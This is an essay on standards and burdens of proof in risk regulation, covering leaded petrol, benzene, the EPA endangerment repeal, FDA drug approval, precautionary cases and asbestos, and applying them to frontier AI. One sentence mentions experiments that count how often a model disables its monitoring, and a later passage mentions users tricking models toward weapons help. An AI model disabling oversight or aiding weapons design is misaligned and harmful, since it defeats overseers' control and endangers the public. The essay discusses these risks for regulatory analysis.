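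If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the threshold formula supports the agency. *C* is $200 million. *H* is the $5 billion loss from the deaths minus the $200 million saved, or $4.8 billion. The threshold probability is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 4.8), or 4%. Under the strictest reading of *Benzene*, a court would not allow action at a probability more than seven times that threshold.

Stevens's opinion allowed OSHA to assume that the solvent caused cancer if reputable scientists supported that assumption, and to report a risk of 1 in 200 on that basis. But OSHA would still need a numerical estimate. If every study had used doses far above those in the workplace, it might be unable to produce one, while under *Ethyl* EPA could still rely on the pattern of results.

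The *Ethyl* test can fail in the other direction, by allowing a rule that costs more than its expected benefits are worth. If the chance that the solvent was dangerous were only 2%, the $200 million equipment would save an expected ten lives, worth $100 million at the same valuation. An agency might still call the danger significant because 500 deaths would be terrible, and a judge who looked only for a rational basis might uphold the rule.

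### Who interprets the words, and who makes the forecast?

The two cases also used different standards of review. In *Ethyl*, EPA needed only a rational basis for its decision, and the majority said it might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. In the workplace law, Congress required "substantial evidence", which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion.

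The judges in *Ethyl* disagreed about how closely they should examine the science. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who voted to uphold the rule, thought review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He preferred to check whether the agency had followed a fair and open procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies broad powers because it expected courts to prevent their irrational use, so judges had to learn enough to follow the argument. The advantage of Leventhal's approach is that a court can reject a baseless forecast even if the agency followed a fair procedure. Bazelon's concern is still reasonable, because four judges had read the same 10,000-page record and found the evidence inadequate.

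Wright's majority required an agency to make findings on questions of fact, but only to give adequate reasons for its predictions "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge". The Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 1983 case about nuclear waste.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices voted to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. A group of herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now interpret statutes for themselves, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

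The justices left deference on facts and policy in place. They also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Earlier rulings based on *Chevron* remain binding precedents. In a case like *Ethyl*, a judge would now decide independently whether "endanger" includes a 5% chance of serious harm. EPA would still estimate the chance, and the judge would still check that estimate only for rationality.

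Wright's majority gave "great deference" to EPA's interpretation, which courts can no longer do after *Loper Bright*, but it also analyzed the statute itself and found the interpretation correct. Congress removed most of the doubt in 1977 by rewriting the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that in EPA's judgment "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Such wording matters more now, because a company challenging a rule has a better chance if it can present its objection as a dispute about what a word means rather than how strong the evidence is.

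### Undoing a finding without refuting the science

A new administration that wants to drop a rule it inherited normally has to issue a new rule and defend its reasons, though those reasons do not have to be scientific. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that in June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges to tighter limits on soot and the Trump administration's request to cancel the limits.

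In December 2009, EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Supreme Court had earlier rejected, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the agency's refusal to decide that question based on the science. The endangerment finding became the basis for limits on car emissions. In August 2025, EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, partly because the agency now considered climate science too uncertain. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA relied on a report by five scientists the Department of Energy had recruited. A federal judge later ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership.

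The final rule of February 2026 withdrew the finding for motor vehicles. *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* points out that the rule did not discuss climate science. EPA instead argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic importance. Finally, it argued that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, so limiting their emissions would be costly and futile.

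If EPA is right about the Act's coverage, the finding is invalid even if all its science is correct. The futility argument, by contrast, depends on a forecast of how much the limits would reduce warming. It also conflicts with Wright's sleeping-pill comparison, since any single source of a global problem can look negligible. EPA can answer that petrol produced nearly all the lead in American air, while the vehicles covered by the 2009 finding produced only about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases. But the Act applies to emissions that "contribute" to dangerous pollution, so the vehicles need not be the main cause.

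EPA based its futility forecast on modelling it did after public comment had closed. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations asked it to reconsider for that reason. Wilkey had made the same complaint about the lead studies, when EPA wanted to regulate. Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that health and environmental groups also sued over the procedure in June 2026.

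The main challenges are before the D.C. Circuit. As of 11 August 2026, the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) listed no decision on the merits or on a request to suspend the repeal while the case is pending. Some challengers asked the court to wait 30 days for EPA to answer the requests for reconsideration, and EPA opposed the delay.

In comments republished by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, had predicted a repeal "for legal reasons, not scientific ones". A repeal on legal grounds could last much longer. If EPA had withdrawn the finding because the evidence was weak, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored it. But if the courts agree that the Act does not cover greenhouse gases, no future EPA can regulate them under it without new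 legislation. Under *Chevron*, a court might have accepted EPA's interpretation as merely reasonable, leaving the next administration free to choose another. Since *Loper Bright*, judges must decide which interpretation is right, and their decision would bind later administrations. Chemnick and Clark (2026), in *EPA invites Supreme Court to upend major climate precedent*, note that EPA's legal argument gives the Supreme Court an opportunity to reconsider *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

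The government's position has also caused it difficulty in another case. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies in state court for the costs of climate change, and the Justice Department supports the companies, arguing that regulating greenhouse gas emissions is EPA's job. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, reported in August that this difficulty may explain why EPA had delayed a similar repeal for power plants. The Supreme Court was due to hear the Boulder case on 5 October.

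### Must an agency put a number on the risk?

The Benzene case shows why requiring numbers can be useful. OSHA's policy had made the size of the danger irrelevant, so the agency had no reason to check its exposure figures or ask whether another chemical deserved more attention. After losing the case, OSHA estimated in 1987 that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's one in a thousand, and it imposed the limit of 1 part per million again.

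That was nine years after the original rule. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures above 1 part per million during those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Some of the delay was OSHA's fault, since it could have attempted an estimate in 1978. But the requirement also became harder to meet. In 1989, OSHA updated its limits for 428 substances in a single rule. An appeals court struck down all of them in 1992, largely because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. Most of OSHA's exposure limits still date from the early 1970s.

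An estimate can also make an agency seem to know more than it does. When a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the sweetener saccharin in 1978, different ways of extrapolating from rats to people gave anything from less than one extra case of cancer in the United States to more than a million. An agency that had to report one figure could have chosen almost any result it wanted. Reporting the whole range would have been more honest, but a judge could not have told from it whether the risk was significant.

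A better rule would require an agency to estimate what it can, publish the range, and explain which gaps prevent it from going further. Courts should then decide how much uncertainty to accept based on the measure. The company in *Reserve Mining* had time to move its waste, and refiners had five years to remove most of the lead. Suggestive studies may be enough to start a gradual measure like these, because the agency can correct it as evidence arrives, but a permanent ban on a valuable product needs a stronger case.

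A statute modelled on the Benzene test could prevent an agency from acting on the largest dangers of frontier AI. Testers can count how often a model disables its monitoring in an experiment, but they have no accepted way to convert that rate into a probability of catastrophe. If the statute instead covered models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, an agency could combine many inconclusive tests, as EPA did with lead. The agency would still have to show that the tests did not all share the same flaw.

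## What changes when the developer must prove safety?

In the lead and benzene cases, the government had to produce evidence of danger. American drug law instead puts the burden of proof on the company. A developer cannot sell a new drug until it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody has done the research, the FDA does not approve the drug.

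Congress built this system in stages. Under a 1906 law, the government could seize adulterated or misbranded drugs, but drugs needed no approval before sale, as a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in a 1973 argument. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died from an untested medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. A 1938 law then required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, as Prometrika's *Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* recounts, Congress also required drugs to be effective.

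### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug's sponsor begins with laboratory and animal tests and then needs the FDA's permission to test the drug on people. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people and mainly test safety. Researchers then look for the right dose in a few hundred patients, and finally test whether the drug works in hundreds or thousands. A dangerous drug can therefore be stopped before many people have taken it.

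The sponsor must supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Here the phrase is the standard of proof the sponsor must meet, whereas in the workplace law it set how closely judges reviewed an agency's decision. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and experts must be able to conclude from it that the drug does what its label claims. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes what makes a trial convincing. Researchers should compare the drug with a control, preferably assign patients at random, and choose their main analysis in advance. The effect must also be large enough to matter to patients.

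Sponsors commonly have to show a result that a useless drug would produce less than 2.5% of the time. The probability that a drug with such a result works also depends on what share of the drugs tested work, so it isn't necessarily 97.5%. Suppose sponsors test 1,000 drugs, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. The table shows the expected results.

| Drugs that really work | Successful trials required | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that fail | Useless drugs as a share of those that pass |
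|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | 22.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 0.6 | 19 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 12.5 | 50 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 0.3 | 95 | 0.08% |

A second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs but almost doubles the number of working drugs that fail. These figures assume that the trials do not share a flaw, which is why, under the guidance, two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones.

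FDA long treated two trials as the normal requirement, although since 1997 Congress has allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as a successful trial of the same drug in a closely related disease. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* reports that two senior FDA officials announced in February 2026 that one trial with confirmatory evidence was now the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the June draft as making the former exception the default. FDA may demand a stricter significance level than 2.5% when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, and the 20% in the table's first row suggests that this is wise. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills urged the agency to apply consistent standards to all new products instead of following "political, personal and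 scientific whims".

Every drug has side effects, so FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label, rather than requiring proof that it is harmless. It accepts weaker evidence of effectiveness for a deadly disease with no good treatment, because rejecting or delaying a working drug would then do more harm. The sponsor always bears the burden of proof, but the standard of proof varies with the harm each mistake would cause, as it should under the threshold formula.

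The investigation continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a side effect affects a share *r* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients has no cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 injuries if a million people took the drug. The FDA can require further safety studies after approval, and can change the label or withdraw the drug. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

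### Thalidomide and the drug lag

In 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, where it was not yet approved. The sedative was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA examiner, repeatedly rejected the company's evidence of safety as inadequate. She was worried about reports of nerve damage and asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA identified only 17 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the drug to doctors for supposed trials.

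Kelsey could not have proved that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused it. If the law had required that proof, American pharmacies would probably have sold the drug for a year or more. The case is good evidence for making companies prove safety, which the 1938 law already did. It is much weaker evidence for the effectiveness requirement that Congress added after the scandal, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative.

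Critics soon argued that the 1962 law was keeping good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16, and that patients had lost more than they gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. This gap became known as the drug lag.

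Defenders replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, American regulation explains only part of the decline. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of what patients lost. When FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had gone on sale under the 1938 law, it found 1,051 ineffective.

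One of Wardell's own examples supports both sides of the dispute over slow drug approval. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s, its maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. But a related drug, timolol, turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks, and the FDA did not approve it for that purpose until 1981.

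Some of the delay came from a shortage of examiners, not from the burden of proof. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that allow FDA to hire more staff, and reviews have become much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. FDA officials still have a reason to be too cautious, because reporters can name the victims of a bad drug but not most of the people who died waiting for a good one.

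### Weak and strong precaution

Drug approval is one example of the precautionary principle, but the name covers rules that demand very different things.

The weak form establishes only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in *Precautions & nature*, provides that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government may act under this rule without being sure, but the rule does not specify when to act or how much evidence is needed. The judges who upheld the limits on leaded petrol in *Ethyl* applied much the same idea.

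The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, this version reverses the burden of proof and is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* gives a narrower version, under which governments should restrict activities with uncertain but potentially serious effects until the uncertainty is "largely resolved". Even this narrower version could keep a technology off the market for decades if nobody knows how to resolve the uncertainty.

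### Antibiotics in animal feed

European courts have tried to limit when precaution can justify a ban. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), decided by what is now the EU General Court.

Farmers gave animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Doctors used closely related antibiotics to treat people. Regulators feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that the resistance would pass to bacteria in humans, and that the related medicines would stop working. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in 1998 because its doctors might later need those medicines, although they were not yet using them.

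The European Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for advice. The committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and concluded that the Danish evidence did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as evidence that resistance could transfer from animals to people, but the committee said the study added nothing new. In December 1998, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in animal feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

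The court upheld the ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before acting, it had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, from excellent, independent experts who were open about their work. The politicians could then decide how much risk society should accept. They could also reject the committee's conclusion if they gave reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

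Pfizer had accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk". According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges agreed that a government could not demand zero risk, but found that the Council had not done so. The ruling therefore did not adopt the strong form of the precautionary principle, which would have required Pfizer to prove that virginiamycin was safe. The Council still had to show some scientific basis for its fear.

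The judges applied these rules more leniently than they stated them. They acknowledged that the committee had never given a proper opinion on the rat study, but excused this because the Council already knew enough to consider the study. They also upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had asked the committee about it. The result is easier to defend than the procedure. Even a modest probability of harm justified the ban, because resistance is, in the court's words, "virtually irreversible", while the main benefit of the additives was that animals reached slaughter weight sooner and on less feed.

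Governments do sometimes lose for lack of a scientific basis. Later in 2002, the same court annulled decisions withdrawing several appetite-suppressing drugs. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* notes that the authorities had reached a different decision in 1996 from "strictly identical" data, and their view of acceptable risk had not changed either.

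### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, now the EU, had less success defending a ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. A member may choose a high level of protection, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence".

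In its 1998 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle did not override these duties. It placed the initial burden of proof on the United States and Canada, which had to show that the ban appeared to lack a proper basis before Europe had to defend it. This rule assigns the burden of proof between governments and does not stop a government from requiring a company to prove that its product is safe.

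The ruling was generous to cautious governments in other respects. A country could act on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected experts, and the risk did not have to reach any minimum size. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from hormones given to cattle. The Appellate Body observed that this could mean up to 371 cancers in an EU of 371 million people. (It applied a figure for women to the whole population, so about half that number would have been more accurate.)

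Europe lost because of the quality of its evidence. Lucier had not studied hormone residues in meat, and the studies of those residues concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. When the Council banned the antibiotic virginiamycin, it had at least some evidence about that drug. The judges in Luxembourg were also reviewing their own legislature, whereas the WTO was enforcing a treaty meant partly to stop countries from disguising trade barriers as health rules.

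Article 5.7 of the WTO treaty gave Europe another option, which it initially chose not to use. The article lets a country adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must then look for better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In 2003, Europe replaced its ban with a new one that was provisional for five of the six hormones. When the dispute returned to the WTO in 2008, the Appellate Body did not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful.

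A duty to review reduces the harm from a false alarm, since a mistaken ban should not last long. It also stops a government from using its own ignorance to justify a ban indefinitely. But provisional measures can easily become permanent. The Council called its antibiotics ban an "interim protective measure", and the EU extended it to all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. New evidence may justify such an extension, but a review clause has little effect unless somebody has the money and the motive to collect the evidence.

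### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, not regulating and everything in between all create risks. Approving timolol, for example, might have harmed patients through side effects, but withholding it left other patients to die of heart attacks. If the FDA had to prove every step safe before taking it, the agency could neither approve the drug nor refuse it. In practice, people who invoke the principle avoid this problem by considering only some of the risks.

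Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that shifting the burden of proof onto companies makes them research the dangers of their products. If a company can sell a product until someone proves it harmful, the company has a reason not to look for harm. Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, argues that under the principle, properly understood, governments should look for serious threats early, which they failed to do with lead and asbestos. The principle does not require them to stop innovation whenever someone can imagine a risk.

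Sachs has the better reply, but it supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, not requiring proof that nothing will go wrong. That requirement leads to the paralysis Sunstein describes. FDA avoids it by making the sponsor show that a drug does more good than harm, which counts the patients who need the drug as well as those it may injure.

The burden and the standard of proof also solve different problems. Reversing the burden alone would not have kept Page's nausea drug off the market, because a manufacturer required to show that the drug was more likely than not safe could still have won with a 55% probability of safety. To match the 30% threshold for withdrawal, the law would have had to require at least a 70% probability of safety. But if nobody had studied the drug, the burden of proof would have decided the case.

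Sunstein's objection still matters for any technology that could prevent serious harm as well as cause it. Someone has to decide which losses count before deciding who must disprove them. A rule that covers only the dangers of a new product will favour existing dangers, however large, because they are familiar.

### A test, a use and an examiner

Reversing the burden of proof works for drugs because a sponsor can pass the test, the drug has a defined use, and competent reviewers examine the evidence. Without a test that sponsors can pass, the requirement becomes a ban. Without a defined use, nobody can compare benefits with risks. Without competent reviewers, approval depends on the sponsor's word or on the length of the review queue.

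All of this exists for some uses of AI. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. A developer can measure how often its software misses a tumour. Most of these devices faced a less demanding review than drugs do, because their makers only had to show that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

A general-purpose model has no comparable label. The same system may write a school essay, repair a company's software and answer questions about viruses, and its risks and benefits depend on who is using it and for what. The drug system has a milder version of this problem, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, but doctors are trained and are liable for their mistakes. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise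 Institute, a think tank, concludes that rules for specific applications would suit large language models better than general rules. Such rules would again give regulators a defined use to assess, but they would not cover dangers that arise before anyone chooses an application, such as the theft of a model that could help people make weapons.

Testing a model costs less than testing a drug, and developers can run the same test millions of times, but the formula for rare side effects still applies. If a million test runs produce no serious failure, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion real tasks. That limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Some users, unlike patients taking a drug, look for ways to make a model dangerous, and they may find methods that the testers never tried. Gradual release also protects people less than a small drug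 trial does if a single user or stolen copy could do widespread damage.

Competent examiners are scarce. Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, but much of the relevant knowledge and most of the evidence remain inside the companies. Examiners would also have to work quickly. A drug stays the same molecule from the start of trials to FDA approval, but a developer may replace a model within months, so an examiner who took a year would often be judging an obsolete product.

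A law that required developers to prove a frontier model safe for every purpose would therefore be close to a ban. Bills that would require approval before release could avoid this by making developers prove narrower claims. A developer might have to show that skilled attackers could not steal the model by known methods, or that the model would not help expert testers design particular weapons even when they tried to trick it. An examiner could check such claims, and a careful company could prove them. But this approach would cover only the dangers that someone had thought of and listed. For any other danger, the government would still have to prove the harm.

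## How often are warnings of future harm wrong?

A law that makes developers prove safety will stop some dangerous products and delay some harmless ones. Whether such a law is worthwhile depends partly on how often warnings turn out to be right. Nobody keeps a list of every warning, so nobody knows the overall rate. The evidence comes mostly from cases picked because the warning had been ignored or because critics thought it was false.

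### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) had experts on various hazards identify the first warnings, how officials responded and what the outcome cost. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the British warnings back to 1898, when the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs.

| Year | Evidence | Response |
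|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Deane reports lung injuries and sharp, glass-like particles | None |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among textile workers | A British inquiry leaves asbestos out of its list of industrial diseases |
| 1911 | Experiments on rats give "reasonable grounds for suspicion" | Officials press for ventilation, but inquiries in 1912 and 1917 find too little evidence to go further |
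| 1930 | 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service have asbestosis, a lung disease | Britain regulates the dust in 1931 |
| 1955 | Long-serving workers have ten times the expected rate of lung cancer | None for over a decade |
| 1960–64 | Researchers link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year | Britain tightens its limits in 1969 but ignores the cancers |

Britain banned asbestos completely in 1998, a century after Deane's report. Under a test like the one in *Ethyl*, which let EPA act on suggestive evidence about leaded petrol, regulators could probably have acted by 1911. Under the Benzene test, which calls for an estimate of the risk, they might have had to wait until 1930. But a lower standard of proof would not have been enough, because the 1931 regulations covered only part of the manufacturing process and the authorities brought just two prosecutions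 under them before 1969.

Asbestos diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear, so it was easy to believe the problem was over. In 1906, a London doctor told the British inquiry that factories now took more care over dust, so disease was less likely. Others repeated this for decades. Each time, it took another generation to find out whether the newer conditions were safe, and by then conditions had changed again. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, but that group excluded anyone who had died of asbestos disease.

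Gee and Greenberg put the cost of asbestos in Europe at €400 billion, counting 400,000 expected deaths at €1 million each. That uses the top of their range of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths, and earlier action could not have prevented all of them. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 of its 52,600 victims. Asbestos did insulate buildings against fire and make brakes work better, but substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s.

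Waiting for more research can be a sincere response to weak evidence, but it also benefits companies that want to keep selling a suspect product. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited respected scientists to dispute any risk from their products, whether or not the risk was real. The directors of the Turner Brothers asbestos company tried to suppress the 1955 cancer findings they had commissioned. Some of the uncertainty about asbestos was real, because rising lung cancer among smokers made it harder to tell which cases asbestos had caused. Hansen and Tickner recommend doing research alongside protective measures, not in place of them.

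Some products do harm before anyone suspects them, and no standard of proof can help until someone does. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a hostile review of the Agency's book, accepts that the asbestos warnings were well founded but points out that the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a complete surprise. That was true only until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals would deplete the layer. The reviewer also thought that guarding against dangers nobody has reason to suspect would rule out almost every invention.

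### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have listed scares that they say led governments to restrict harmless things. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 such cases and accepted only four as false alarms. A case counted if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

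| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution involved a risk of its own | 6 | Limits on nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Cancer warnings on saccharin |

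The other three false alarms led to a mass vaccination against swine flu, extra maize planting in case a crop disease returned, and the FDA's long reluctance to allow food irradiation. That reluctance was the same kind of mistake as the drug lag.

The 88 cases are accusations of false alarm, so four out of 88, or about 5%, isn't the error rate of regulators. Most of the cases came from four works by people who already thought that governments overreact. Some of the accusations were plainly wrong, since they included global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The review is therefore good evidence that critics often cry "false alarm" too readily, but much weaker evidence of how often regulators raise false alarms.

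The result also depends on how the 32 uncertain cases turn out. If all of them were real dangers, 4 of the 64 cases in the "real", "uncertain" and "false alarm" groups would be false alarms, or 6%. If all of them were harmless, 36 of the 64 would be false alarms, or 56%. Hansen and colleagues in effect placed the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, and that burden is hard to meet. For example, Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

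In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to the "real" group as well. He argued that the reviewers had counted risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance because no safe dose was known or because some studies had found a correlation that might not be causal. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms are few.

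Two of the categories leave out harms that critics care about. The MMR vaccine scare does not count because no regulator withdrew the vaccine, even though many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. If the alarm about nuclear power was false, it could easily have done more harm than the four accepted cases combined, because the United States burned fossil fuels instead. Hansen and Tickner reply that the critics ignored radioactive waste and high construction costs, and that orders for new plants were falling years before the Three Mile Island accident. Their reply reasonably explains why utilities stopped building plants, but it does not settle whether the public's fear of accidents was justified.

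### Was the harm averted, or was it never coming?

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme in December because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. The programme cost over $120 million, and lawsuits probably cost the government another $100 million.

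Acting on a warning that turns out to be wrong can still have been reasonable. The much milder flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If a $135 million programme could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth funding as long as the probability of a pandemic was above 135/3,900, or about 3.5%. Vaccines never work that well, but if this one had prevented only a third of the loss, the threshold would still have been only about 10%. Ford's advisers had good reason to think the risk was higher than that, since every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic.

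They gave less thought to waiting. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. The chairman's colleagues feared that distributing it would take too long, but storing it would have spared people the side effects of a vaccine they turned out not to need.

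This was clearly a false alarm, because swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, and American vaccinations could not explain its absence from other countries. Most cases lack such a comparison, so it can be hard to tell whether a precaution worked or was never needed. For example, the iron ore waste in *Reserve Mining* is also on the list of 88, and Duluth has seen no clear rise in cancer. That could be because the fibres were harmless or because the company stopped dumping them in time.

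### Locking people up as a precaution

This problem is especially serious when the precaution is to confine someone. Psychiatrists seldom learn about their false alarms, because a patient who stays locked up cannot show that they would have been harmless outside. If a released patient kills somebody, however, newspapers will report it.

A Supreme Court ruling exposed some mistaken predictions of violence in New York. The state had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital after his prison sentence ended, without offering him the jury hearing available to other patients. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Court held that this denied him equal protection of the law, and the state then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary mental hospitals. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that officials had considered them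 among the most dangerous mental patients in New York and had detained them for 14 years on average. In the four and a half years after the move, 20% of them assaulted someone, and only 24 went back to a secure hospital.

*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) found that after four years about half of these patients were still in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% were dead. Some of the patients who assaulted nobody might have assaulted someone if they had not been supervised. The follow-up is therefore strong evidence that most of the patients did not need maximum security, but weaker evidence that they would have been safe if released.

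Texas used similar predictions to decide whether to sentence people to death. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) concerned Thomas Barefoot, who had been convicted of murdering a police officer. Before he could receive a death sentence, the state had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" he would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. His four earlier convictions were for drugs and illegal possession of firearms. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified in answer to hypothetical questions. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute", and the jury took an hour to decide.

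The American Psychiatric Association told the justices that its members were wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The majority allowed the testimony anyway. Justice Byron White wrote that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that the defence could expose weak predictions through cross-examination and its own experts. Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at the trial, and Texas paid up to $500 towards investigation and experts for defendants who could not afford them.

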